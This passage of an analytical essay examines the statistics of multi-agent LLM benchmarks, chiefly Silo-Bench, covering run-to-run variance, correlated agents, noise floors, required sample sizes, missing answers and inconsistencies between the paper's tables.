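This result doesn't carry over directly to Silo-Bench. If every agent sees the same question, messages can't add information, although the extra computation may still help. In Silo-Bench each agent has different data, so a vote among agents that never communicate would usually fail. Communication can help when information is split, but it doesn't always. In his own experiment, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence for a four-option question. Debate beat a baseline with a smaller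 budget but did worse than both random guessing and a control in which the messages had mismatched content.

For Silo-Bench, the more relevant comparison is the single agent that receives all the data. It answers once, while a team of 100 agents may be activated thousands of times. If the single agent could use an equal budget to answer repeatedly and take the most common answer, it might do better, which would make the coordination cost higher than the published figures.

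Equal token budgets also bias results. Meng and colleagues limited several systems to the number of tokens their own method had used on the same question. With Gemma-3-4B, a standard debate system answered 7.2% of questions correctly under this limit, compared with 24.7% for a single agent. The debaters had to divide the tokens among many messages, and the researchers graded their answers even when the limit had cut them short.

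## What one run per configuration can show

A score can change when researchers repeat a run with the same data, round budget and scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues ran each Silo-Bench configuration once on each task, so their results can't show how much scores vary between runs. Other groups have measured this variation, mostly in tests of single agents.

### Where the variation comes from

A score depends on the task instances, the model's sampling and the serving system. In Silo-Bench, a task instance is one draw of the data, and some draws are easier than others. A nearly sorted list, for example, needs little work. Sampling is the random choice of each next token from the probabilities that the model computes. The serving system is the hardware and software that run the model, and it can also change the output.

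A fixed data seed controls the task instances, but not which tokens the software draws or how the server computes the probabilities. Using only one seed also makes it impossible to tell how much the choice of instances affects the results, since another seed might have favoured a different model.

Some variation remains even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware and on what other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then generates all later tokens from a different text.

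*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same software repair at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, and the runs diverged at the 94th. In one run, the model began to search for a piece of code, looked in a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it began to check the source code in general, looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

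Temperature 0 did delay the split. Runs of another model, DeepSWE-preview, typically diverged at token 5 with the usual temperature of 1 and at token 56 with temperature 0. But the scores varied just as much from run to run. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each configuration 30 times and likewise found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7. Choosing temperature 0 for stability can also change the ability being measured. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature 0.

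One method may be more exposed to bad luck than another. According to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, a method that calls the model more often has more chances to encounter the website in a bad state.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) measured run-to-run variation almost by accident. It describes a team of agents that suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. One agent ranks the possible diseases, and others then check the result, propose follow-up questions and write an explanation. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time to see what each contributed. None of them can affect the ranking, but the share of patients whose disease was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points over 624 cases, because each test called the ranking agent again at a temperature of 0.3. The largest change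 was an increase when the researchers removed the agent that writes the explanation, which could be misread as evidence that writing the explanation had made the earlier diagnosis worse.

### Why 100 agents in one run are not 100 trials

Agents in a run exchange messages, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The 100 answers from a 100-agent run are therefore weaker evidence than 100 independent answers. If one agent collects everyone's figures and announces the wrong maximum, the other 99 will probably submit it. If the 30th agent in a prefix-sum relay makes an arithmetic mistake, the 70 agents after it inherit the error.

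The size of this effect depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two agents in the same run. It is 0 if the agents' results are independent and 1 if the whole team is always right or always wrong. When each agent is right with probability p, the variance of the share of correct answers in a run is

p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With independent agents the bracket equals 1. Otherwise the run carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent agents would:

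effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For N = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.9) = 100/90.1, or about 1.1, so the hundred answers provide little more information than a single answer.

| Correlation ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of agents when N = 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation between agents makes the effective sample size much smaller than the number of agents. As a team grows, its effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 no team provides more information than ten independent agents. An error bar that treated the 100 answers as independent would be about three times too narrow at ρ = 0.1 and more than nine times too narrow at ρ = 0.9.

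Zhang and colleagues don't report ρ, and it probably differs between tasks. Researchers don't need to know it if they calculate one score for each run and base the error bar on how much those scores differ. Thirty runs then count as 30 observations, whether the teams have two agents or 100.

### Two setups that should have scored the same

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy tested whether agents do better when they can learn from each other's failures. They used the 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench described earlier, with the message fault repaired, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt each task twice at temperature 0. When an attempt failed, the harness stored the last three actions as warnings for the next attempt.

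The experiment compared three setups. The first did not use the stored warnings. In the second, the harness put a summary of them in the agent's prompt at the start. In the third, the harness monitored the agent's actions and added a warning whenever the agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. All three setups succeeded 54% of the time on the second attempt, so the warnings made no detectable difference.

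No warnings existed yet in the first attempts, so the three setups should have performed alike, but they succeeded 54%, 62% and 44% of the time. Averaged over both attempts, the prompt summary scored 58% and the action warnings 49%. This 9-point gap came entirely from the first attempts, when there was no information to share, but a reader who saw only the averages would have taken it for an advantage of one way of sharing information.

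Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran everything again, on the same tasks but with new calls to the model. They call this a second seed, but unlike a Silo-Bench seed, it changed nothing about the data. These are the gaps in success rate on the first attempts, in percentage points:

| Comparison | First seed | Second seed | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings minus action warnings | +10 | 0 | +5 |
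| Prompt summary minus action warnings | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |
| Prompt summary minus no warnings | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |

The 18-point gap had looked convincing. Even after correcting for three comparisons, its p-value was 0.012, so chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy had suspected that the code for the prompt summary was subtly changing the agent's behaviour, but they withdrew that explanation when the gap vanished.

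The gap of 0 in the second seed also hides a lot of variation. On 13 of the 100 tasks, only the setup without warnings succeeded, and on another 13, only the setup with action warnings did, so the differences happened to cancel out.

The first row is the cleanest comparison because, according to the code, neither setup does anything extra when there are no warnings. In a separate check on ten tasks, the three setups sent identical first requests to the model. The conversations diverged once the simulated customer, also played by Haiku, wrote its first message. Over both seeds, the gap in the first row was 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12. For the second row, the upper end of the interval was about +15.

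This is the *noise floor*, the difference in score between two setups that should perform the same. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared it with ten reported gains from eight papers on multi-agent coordination. Seven were below 12 points, including a 6-point gap in Silo-Bench between peer-to-peer messaging and broadcast for GPT-OSS-120B. One was between 12 and 15 points, and two were larger.

This doesn't show that the seven gains are noise. The papers used other models, tasks, measures and sample sizes, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy acknowledge that their table makes the kind of comparison they argue against. They offer it as a reason to measure the floor in each setting. The floor also falls as the number of tasks grows, because chance differences average out. With several thousand tasks, a 6-point gain could be too large to plausibly be due to chance.

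The floor differed in the two other settings, which had 30 tasks each. On airline tasks, Haiku had almost no gaps on first attempts. On retail tasks, the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gaps of 3 to 20 points, and the prompt summary started behind instead of ahead. Neither result is precise, because with 30 tasks a single task changes the score by 3.3 points.

The same limit applies to their estimate of how much of the floor comes from the model provider alone. They ran each setup against itself on 30 tasks, found gaps of at most 3.3 points, and concluded that the provider adds at most about 3 points. But 3.3 points is a net difference of one task in 30, which doesn't rule out a much larger effect.

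For this kind of study, they propose counting only attempts in which the coordination method could affect the result, which here are second attempts at tasks where the first attempt failed. These succeeded 14% of the time with the prompt summary and 29% with no warnings, but only eight tasks had different outcomes under the two setups, far too few to show that the summary did harm.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

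Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also calculate how many tasks a study needs to detect a gain of a given size. In their table, they assume a starting success rate of 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Gain to detect | Tasks per setup, different tasks for each | Tasks per setup, same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,003 |
| 10 points | 388 | 249 |
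| 15 points | 170 | 110 |
| 20 points | 93 | 61 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Running both setups on the same tasks reduces the number needed by about a third, because neither setup can then lead just because its tasks were easier. The reduction depends on how often the two setups get different results on the same task, which happened on 32% of tasks in the first seed.

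The retail part of τ²-bench has 114 public tasks. If both setups get the same tasks, one pass can detect a 15-point gain but not a 10-point gain. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest three passes to detect a 10-point gain. This approach treats each repeat attempt at a task as a new task, which is reasonable for comparing the setups on these 114 tasks but less convincing as evidence about customer service in general.

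### What repeated runs of single agents show

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software, many more tasks than most multi-agent benchmarks have. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

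At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36 runs of each agent, and detecting a 2-point improvement would take nine. Two runs are enough to detect a 5-point improvement, and one may be enough for 10 points. These numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. With fewer tasks, scores vary more from run to run, so researchers would need more runs.

A model's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. With one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a test of coding assistants. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 had an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Of the 32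 test scenarios, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. A single run could therefore have given a reliable total score, but not a reliable list of the scenarios the model can handle.

When agents are compared on a single task, luck can't average out across tasks, so the noise between runs can be larger than the differences between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, and scored each run by the chance that the improved program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The six pairings' average scores were within 0.0095 of each other, but the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107.

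When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that used the same model by their average scores over three runs, the weaker pairing scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

The same design could detect a larger effect. Replacing the model GLM-5.3 Flash with the bigger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven times the standard error. Even so, someone who ran each model once would have picked the worse one 28% of the time.

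*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates variation between an agent's runs from noise in the scoring. Agents have up to eight hours to make a scientific program run faster, and the score is the average share of running time saved over 32 tasks. When the researchers rescored the same finished programs, the standard deviation of the score was about 1.5 points. When the agents started afresh, it was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Part of the difference between two runs may therefore come from the scoring, although three runs per agent are too few to tell precisely how much.

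Averaging over many tasks also reduces the variation between runs. In an earlier version of the benchmark with eight agents and three runs each, an agent's score on one task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but its total over 32 tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. The best two agents and the worst one kept their ranks in all three runs, while agents in the middle swapped places with their neighbours.

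Repeated runs don't always vary much. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 scenarios in which a user sends pictures and asks the agent to do something with them. They repeated the whole test three times with two models. The standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the models' ranks didn't change. Much of this variation may have come from the AI judge, whose scores for one fixed set of transcripts varied by 0.8 to 0.95 points.

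This result is encouraging for the benchmark, but it is a fairly easy test of the ranking. Both models scored 41.5% in the main results, and the nearest other scores were 36.4% and 48.1%, so a change of a point or two could not have moved either past any of the other models. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The result supports using single runs to distinguish models at least 5 points apart on this test, but it doesn't show which of two models with the same score is better.

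A small gap between averages can be misleading even when each average comes from many runs. In Potatmitis and colleagues' data, the best reasoning strategy on one set of questions beat the second-best in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Someone who ran each strategy once would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one win.

None of these studies repeated runs of a large team whose members hold different data. A team's results may vary more between runs than a single agent's because one bad message can affect everyone, or less if agents check each other's work and correct chance errors. The single-agent figures are therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem and can't give an error bar for Silo-Bench.

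### When one run is defensible

A single run per task is reasonable if researchers report only an average over many tasks and care only about large differences. On Accelerate Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, and the best model from another company scored 49.2%. Allowing for the choice of tasks, Sonnet 5.5 led every model from other companies by at least 13 points, several times the variation between runs. Further down the table, one run per agent was not enough to distinguish any agent from the next.

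Cost can also justify running a configuration only once. A full pass of Accelerate Bench can take up to 256 hours of agent time, and in the earlier version four of the 12 agents ran only once because of the expense. One run of an expensive agent is still more informative than none. The researchers also warn readers that a difference of a few points between single runs doesn't establish a ranking, and such results should be published with that warning.

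One run is also enough to show that something can happen. If a team of 100 agents agrees on a wrong answer once, such teams can do this, and the log may show how. Estimating how often they do it takes more runs. A trend across many configurations has better support than any single point in it, because chance would have to shift all the points in the same direction.

Single runs can't support a claim that a team reliably solves a particular task, or a ranking of teams a few points apart.

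### More tasks or more repeats

With a fixed budget, researchers can test more tasks or repeat the ones they have. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) suggests that testing more tasks makes scores less noisy. Three nearly identical training runs of a model had scores that differed by 1.5 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks. The researchers attribute most of this variation to noise in the testing and little to the training.

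Simple arithmetic shows when new tasks are the better buy. Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and runs each one r times. The variance of the average score is

(B + W/r)/T,

where B is the variance in difficulty between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. More tasks shrink both parts, while more repeats shrink only W.

Suppose each run by a team has a 90% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, with no partial credit. Then B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The table gives the standard error of the average in percentage points. The third column applies if the researcher wants to know about all tasks of this kind and the benchmark's tasks are a sample of them. The last column applies if only the benchmark's tasks matter.

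| Design | Runs | Error for all tasks of this kind | Error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, once each | 30 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 30 tasks, three times each | 90 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 90 tasks, once each | 90 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 10 tasks, nine times each | 90 | 13.0 | 3.2 |

Tripling the number of runs by repeating the same 30 tasks reduces the error for all tasks only from 9.1 to 8.0 points. Spending the same money on 60 new tasks instead reduces it to 5.3 points. If only the tasks in the benchmark matter, the three larger designs are equally good.

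Comparing two systems on the same tasks removes the variation in task difficulty that affects both, so the comparison would have smaller errors than those in the third column. New tasks would still have the advantage, because each system may be better at different tasks.

More tasks aren't always available. In a coding benchmark, for example, people have to write and check each new repair problem. A program generates Silo-Bench's data, so a new seed provides new instances with no extra work beyond the run itself. Running new seeds would show whether a result depends on the particular numbers, but a new list to sort is still a sorting task, so the benchmark would have the same 30 kinds of problem.

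Some repeats are necessary in any case, because without them nobody can estimate W or tell a hard task from an unlucky run. The repeats needn't cover the whole benchmark. Running a random tenth of the tasks three times and the rest once would add 20% to the number of runs.

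## What to check before reading a coordination score, worked through on Silo-Bench

DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9% on Silo-Bench across all tasks, team sizes and communication methods, compared with 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three are open-weight models from 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are weak evidence of what teams of agents can do now.

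Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to a "Communication-Reasoning Gap". They argue that agents communicate well but fail to combine what they receive into a correct answer. The agents, they report, exchange plenty of messages and often find a sensible pattern without instructions, such as sending everything to agent 0 when the task is to find the largest number. Their evidence is success rates, partial scores, a single-agent baseline and a classification of failures, all of which depend on how the benchmark treats missing answers, round limits and single runs.

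### What the percentage averages

Zhang and colleagues write that even the strongest model "fails nearly two-thirds of the time". That treats its 36.9% score as the share of runs that succeeded, but their formula averages the share of agents that were correct.

DeepSeek's task scores confirm that the tables follow the formula. Each score is for one task and one communication method, averaged over six runs, one for each team size. If a run could only succeed or fail, the only possible scores would be 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% and 100%, but the table contains many others, including 52% and 99%.

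DeepSeek scored 99% with broadcast on the averaging task, so at least one of the six runs included a wrong or missing answer. The teams were therefore unanimously right in at most five of the six runs, or 83%. On the checksum task with shared files, DeepSeek scored 2%. One unanimously correct run would have raised that to at least 17%, so no team got the task fully right. A single correct agent in the team of ten would be enough to produce the 2%.

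Zhang and colleagues define unanimous success, meaning every agent in a team has the right answer, but don't publish scores for it. It can never be higher than the average share of correct agents, so for DeepSeek it is at most 36.9%.

### How many answers are missing

The paper doesn't report submission rates, but as shown earlier, they can't be lower than the average partial score. The share of missing answers is therefore at most 100% minus that score.

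| Largest possible share of missing answers | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 65% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 56% | 88% | 99% |

The true shares may be far lower, because wrong answers also reduce the partial score. Only DeepSeek's upper limit at Level I is tight enough to be useful. Qwen's 1.0% success rate at Level III could mean that its agents almost always submitted wrong answers or that they hardly ever submitted anything.

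The failure analysis covers 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found premature submission in 112 runs, consensus failure in 90 and computation error in 86. A run can have more than one of these labels. A program assigned the labels by fixed rules. Two people reviewed some of the runs and agreed closely with each other, so the labels are probably reliable for what they cover.

None of the labels is for timeouts, so it matters whether the program treats a null answer next to correct ones as disagreement. In one published example with 100 agents, the researchers report three distinct answers: 97 agents submitted 1182, one submitted 1176 and one submitted 1167. That adds up to 99 agents. The last one may have submitted nothing, which would mean that the program doesn't count a null as a distinct answer, or the 97 may be a mistake.

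Silo-Bench reports both consensus failure and computation error in 52 runs, so 124 of the 148 failed runs in the sample have at least one of these labels (90 + 86 − 52). If nulls don't count toward either label, a run in which all submitted answers are correct can have neither. At most 24 of the failed runs, or 16%, can therefore have failed only because some agents gave no answer.

If nulls count as disagreement, the 90 consensus failures could include runs in which the agents agreed but some didn't submit an answer. A developer who read that figure might try to improve how agents resolve disagreements, when the problem in those runs was missing submissions.

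The limit of 24 is based on the assumptions that "success" means unanimous success and that the researchers looked for consensus failures only in tasks where all agents should give the same answer. The rule as printed would flag even a perfect prefix-sum run as a consensus failure, because each agent in that task has a different correct answer.

Missing answers can greatly affect this kind of analysis. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a planner reads the requirements, an executor does the work and a verifier approves or rejects it. When the verifiers gave a verdict, they approved 49.4% of the submissions that the scoring program rejected. They gave no verdict in another 942 cases. Including these as failures to give a verdict lowered the rate of wrong approvals to 22.3%.

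Including the missing verdicts makes the verifiers look better, because a verifier that gives no verdict can't wrongly approve anything. Kim and colleagues publish both figures and explain that the 49.4% describes the quality of the verdicts given, while the 22.3% is a conservative estimate for the whole process.

They are also more lenient than Silo-Bench about mistakes in handing in the work. A run that fails only the check on the final approval file still counts as a pass, because that file records a formality and not the quality of the work.

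### Whether the round limit mattered

As shown earlier, if the failed runs' average length of 12.7 rounds counts each timeout as 100 rounds, at most 11.8% of failed runs can have timed out. In a sample with 148 failures, that would be at most 17 runs. If the failed runs that ended early lasted 8.3 rounds on average, like the successful ones, only about 5% of failures were timeouts.

This also limits how many runs had missing answers, since any run with a null answer must have lasted all 100 rounds.

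But the average may leave out timeouts, and it may come from an untypical set of runs. Just over half of the 301 runs in the failure analysis succeeded, but the best model's average success rate was 36.9%, and its unanimous success rate can't be higher than that. So these runs can't be representative of all 1,620, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they chose them.

All the failures that Silo-Bench describes in detail come from DeepSeek's logs. If the average run lengths also come from those logs, they don't cover the other two models. Even an average over all three models could hide a problem with one of them. If one model had a third of the failed runs and all the timeouts, up to 35% of its failed runs could have timed out.

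The first model to check is Qwen, whose communication density with broadcast was only 0.13. The researchers appear to count a broadcast as one message to each of the other agents, so the average Qwen agent made 0.13 broadcasts per run and at least 87% of agents made none. Those agents may have submitted a guess straight away or waited for messages until round 100, and the 4.5% success rate is consistent with both. They were not competent communicators, so the general conclusion about communication doesn't fit Qwen, one of the three models, when agents use broadcast.

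Chu and colleagues explain how they sampled failures for MASBench better than Silo-Bench does. For every combination of model, communication setting and difficulty, they ranked the runs by score and kept the lowest 30%. They drew their cases at random from this pool, and they warn that the resulting percentages describe the selected failures, not the whole benchmark. Silo-Bench's percentages need a similar warning. Those percentages are also calculated from all 301 runs, including the successful ones, so the 37.2% for premature submission understates how common it was among failures.

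### Whether the baseline follows the same rules

The single agent used to calculate the coordination cost has no teammates to wait for and no rounds to use up. Only the team can therefore produce null answers through waiting, stranding or timeouts, and each one raises the calculated cost. The single agent could still give an unreadable answer, and the paper doesn't explain how that would be scored.

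Zhang and colleagues publish the single-agent baseline only for GPT-OSS-120B. They refer readers to an appendix for the full results, but it has no single-agent scores.

Each single-agent baseline score also seems to come from only 30 answers. The scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, such as 96.7% (29 of 30), and each level has ten tasks, so the agent apparently answered each task three times. On Level II tasks with as much data as a team of 100 would have, it was right four times out of 30, or 13.3%. Teams of 100 scored 5.0%, which gives a coordination cost of 62.4%. If the single agent had given two fewer correct answers, the coordination cost would have been 25%.

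The cost sometimes falls as teams grow, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as rising steadily. At Level I it falls from 33.1% with ten agents to 24.2% with 20, and at Level II from 80.0% with 50 agents to 62.4% with 100.

The single agent's results also show that the tasks get harder as the team grows, because the total amount of data grows with it. At Level I, the single agent's success rate fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with 100 agents' worth, so part of the decline in large teams may have little to do with coordination. A team can avoid some of this difficulty because each agent's own share stays the same size, but an agent that collects everyone's raw data has to read as much as the single agent does.

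A baseline for each task would help explain some very low scores. DeepSeek's teams scored zero on seven of the 30 tasks, with every communication method and at every team size. One of the seven is computing a moving average, for which an agent mostly needs a few numbers from its neighbours. Across the three methods and six team sizes, 561 agents were given this task, and essentially none got it right.

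A single GPT-OSS agent could do at least some of these seven tasks. Given two agents' worth of data, it got 27 of 30 answers right at Level II, which has ten tasks with three answers each. It can have missed all three answers on at most one task, so it solved at least one of the two on which DeepSeek's teams always scored zero. By the same reasoning, it solved at least three of the five such tasks at Level III.

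DeepSeek's zeros could therefore come from poor coordination, from the model's weakness on those problems, or from a grading rule that its teams' answers never met. When even teams of two agents always score zero on a task, it makes sense to check the grader and the required answer format before blaming coordination.

### Whether the difference is larger than the noise

GPT-OSS-120B scored 20.3% with peer-to-peer messaging and 14.4% with broadcast. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this model works best with targeted messages. Each score is an average over 180 runs (30 tasks at six team sizes). If each run is treated as either a success or a failure, the standard error of the difference is

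√(0.203 × 0.797/180 + 0.144 × 0.856/180) ≈ 0.040,

or 4.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.9-point difference then runs from about −2 to +14 points. Peer-to-peer messaging is probably better for this model, but broadcast could also be slightly better.

The true interval may be narrower than this approximation because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than all-or-nothing results, and both methods were tested on the same tasks. It may instead be wider because the 180 runs cover only 30 tasks. A team that fails at a task with 20 agents will often fail with 50 too, so the runs provide less information than 180 independent ones.

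DeepSeek's published task scores allow a better calculation. A reader can subtract one method's score from another's on each of the 30 tasks and see how much the differences vary.

| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast minus peer-to-peer | +2.0 points | −3.6 to +7.5 |
| Broadcast minus shared files | +8.7 points | +2.2 to +15.3 |
| Peer-to-peer minus shared files | +6.8 points | −1.2 to +14.7 |

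Broadcast seems to be better than shared files for DeepSeek, though the difference is barely significant after correcting for three comparisons. Treating all the runs as independent would have given a wider interval that includes zero, from −1 to +19 points. The other two comparisons are inconclusive. On some tasks, the average ordering is reversed by a large margin. For example, DeepSeek scored 63% on the load-balancing task with shared files and 3% with peer-to-peer messaging.

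Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different prompts would help DeepSeek teams that used peer-to-peer messaging. Adding a planning round before the agents exchanged data raised the success rate from 39.9% to 47.2% at Level II, and from 11.5% to 17.8% at Level III. Each score comes from only 60 runs, so by the same rough method the uncertainty in the gain is about ±18 points at Level II and ±13 at Level III.

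The researchers tried two other prompt changes, and all three changes beat the original prompt at all three levels. These nine improvements are weaker evidence than they seem, because at each level the three changes are compared with the same 60 runs of the original prompt. If those runs scored low by chance, every change would look like an improvement. Running the original prompt a second time would show how much of the gain is real. In the noise-floor study, an 18-point gap disappeared on a second pass.

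Rankings of many configurations are especially unreliable. One part of TeamBench (Kim et al.) tested all 27 teams that can be formed by assigning three models to three roles, running each team on 25 tasks with three seeds. The rankings from different seeds had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order every time. The result flipped between seeds in 28.9% of team-task pairs. TeamBench therefore focuses on each model's average performance in each role and puts little weight on the exact order of the 27 teams.

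### Whether the tables agree

Each level has the same number of tasks, so the overall score for a team size should equal the average of its scores at the three levels. The scores for GPT-OSS-120B don't match in this way. In the summary table, teams of two have a success rate of 34.4%. In the table of coordination costs, their success rates at the three levels are 82.0%, 62.0% and 41.0%, an average of 61.7%.

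| GPT-OSS-120B, number of agents | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the summary table | 34.4% | 28.0% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Average of the levels in the coordination-cost table | 61.7% | 44.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The single agent averaged 88.9% when given two agents' worth of data. The coordination cost for teams of two is therefore 31% using one table and 61% using the other.

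The paper doesn't explain the difference, and three possible explanations fail. The second row can't show a single communication method, because it averages 28.3% and GPT-OSS's best method averaged only 20.3%. It can't show unanimous success, because that would be lower than the first row, and the second row is higher. It also can't show the partial score, which was 52.0% for teams of two.

The 82.0% can't be an average of the 30 runs that the design calls for (ten tasks, each under three communication methods). Each run with a team of two scores 0%, 50% or 100%, so the nearest possible averages over 30 runs are 81.7% and 83.3%.

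Zhang and colleagues appear to combine figures from both tables in one argument. They compare a 15-point gap between Level I and Level III for single agents, which comes from the coordination-cost table, with a gap of "over 18 percentage points" for teams, which matches the summary table. In the coordination-cost table, the teams' gap is 32.5 points, which would support their argument more strongly.

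DeepSeek's results have smaller mismatches. With ten agents, its scores of 68.7%, 28.3% and 10.0% at the three levels average 35.7%, but the same table gives 39.9%. Its overall partial score is given as 47.1%, but the average is 58.5% over the three levels and 59.9% over the six team sizes. This difference matters because Silo-Bench uses the gap between the partial score and the success rate as evidence. The overall gap is about 10 points with the lower partial score and about 22 with the higher ones.

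At least one run also seems to be missing. DeepSeek's teams of two scored 36.2% at Level III, which is possible with 29 runs but not with 30, where the nearest possible scores are 35.0% and 36.7%. The score of 17.2% for teams of five also fits 29 runs but not 30. The paper doesn't mention any excluded runs.

The researchers score a missing answer as wrong, but they seem to have left one missing run out of the average. This changes little here, since counting the run as zero would have given 35.0% instead of 36.2%. With more missing runs, the choice of rule could affect the results.

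### What the partial score adds

At Level I, DeepSeek had a partial score of 88.0% and a success rate of 62.0%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the 26-point gap as evidence that the agents had nearly all the information they needed but failed to turn it into a correct answer.

The 26-point gap must come from agents whose answers earned only partial credit, since a missing answer presumably earns zero on both scores. Missing answers could even have narrowed the gap, if some of the agents that submitted nothing would otherwise have submitted nearly correct answers.

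A nearly correct answer doesn't prove that an agent had nearly all the data. At Level I, an agent that calculates an average from a third of its teammates' numbers could easily come close enough to earn credit. Its mistake was to submit without the rest of the data, but its result still adds to the gap that Silo-Bench attributes to poor integration.

The failure labels are more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues labeled a run as a computation error only if the log confirmed that an agent had all the data and still gave a wrong answer. They found 86 such runs, more than half the number that failed. But premature submission, where an agent submits without some of the data, was more common. They count this as a reasoning failure too, because the agent should have noticed that data was missing. It could just as well count as a communication failure, because the data never reached the agent.

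Each label also applies to a whole run. A single agent's arithmetic mistake is enough to mark a run with 100 agents as a computation error, so the counts don't show what went wrong for most agents.

### Which findings survive

The clearest result is the drop in DeepSeek's success rate as teams grow, from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. Chance can't explain this 43-point drop. Each rate is an average of about 90 runs, so the rough method gives an uncertainty of ±13 points on the drop, or about ±22 if all the runs on the same task count as one observation.

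Missing answers can't explain the whole drop either. The bounds used earlier to compare the models show that at least 61.2% of the submitted answers were right in teams of two, but at most 39% in teams of 100 (the success rate of 18.1% divided by the partial score of 46.5%). DeepSeek's partial scores are inconsistent, but missing answers could account for the entire drop only if the true partial score for teams of 100 was below 30%, rather than the reported 46.5%.

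The round limit is also unlikely to be the main cause of the drop, as explained earlier. But the drop reflects more than coordination, because the amount of data grows with the team. There is no single-agent baseline for DeepSeek to show how much harder the extra data makes the tasks.

DeepSeek's lead over the other two models in correct answers delivered also looks reliable, because it appears at every level, at every team size and with every communication method. However, missing answers could explain the lead at Levels II and III.

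Tasks that need more communication also lower teams' success rates more than single agents', and this holds in both of the conflicting GPT-OSS tables. The single agent's average success rate fell by 23% between Level I and Level III, from 63.9% to 48.9%. The teams' rate fell by 68% in the summary table and 71% in the coordination-cost table.

Another benchmark supports the general finding that teams struggle when each agent has only part of the information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes HiddenBench, which uses 65 tasks to test whether agents can pool what they know. Across 15 models, teams with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the information.

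But HiddenBench points to a different cause. Its agents failed to consider what others might know but had not yet mentioned. They settled too early on the evidence they all had and left important facts that only some of them held unexplored. These agents failed to exchange information, whereas Zhang and colleagues think the main problem comes after the exchange.

*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes teams of agents as fragile when they grow, even on very simple tasks. This is weaker support because five of its seven authors also worked on Silo-Bench.

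### What a benchmark should log and report

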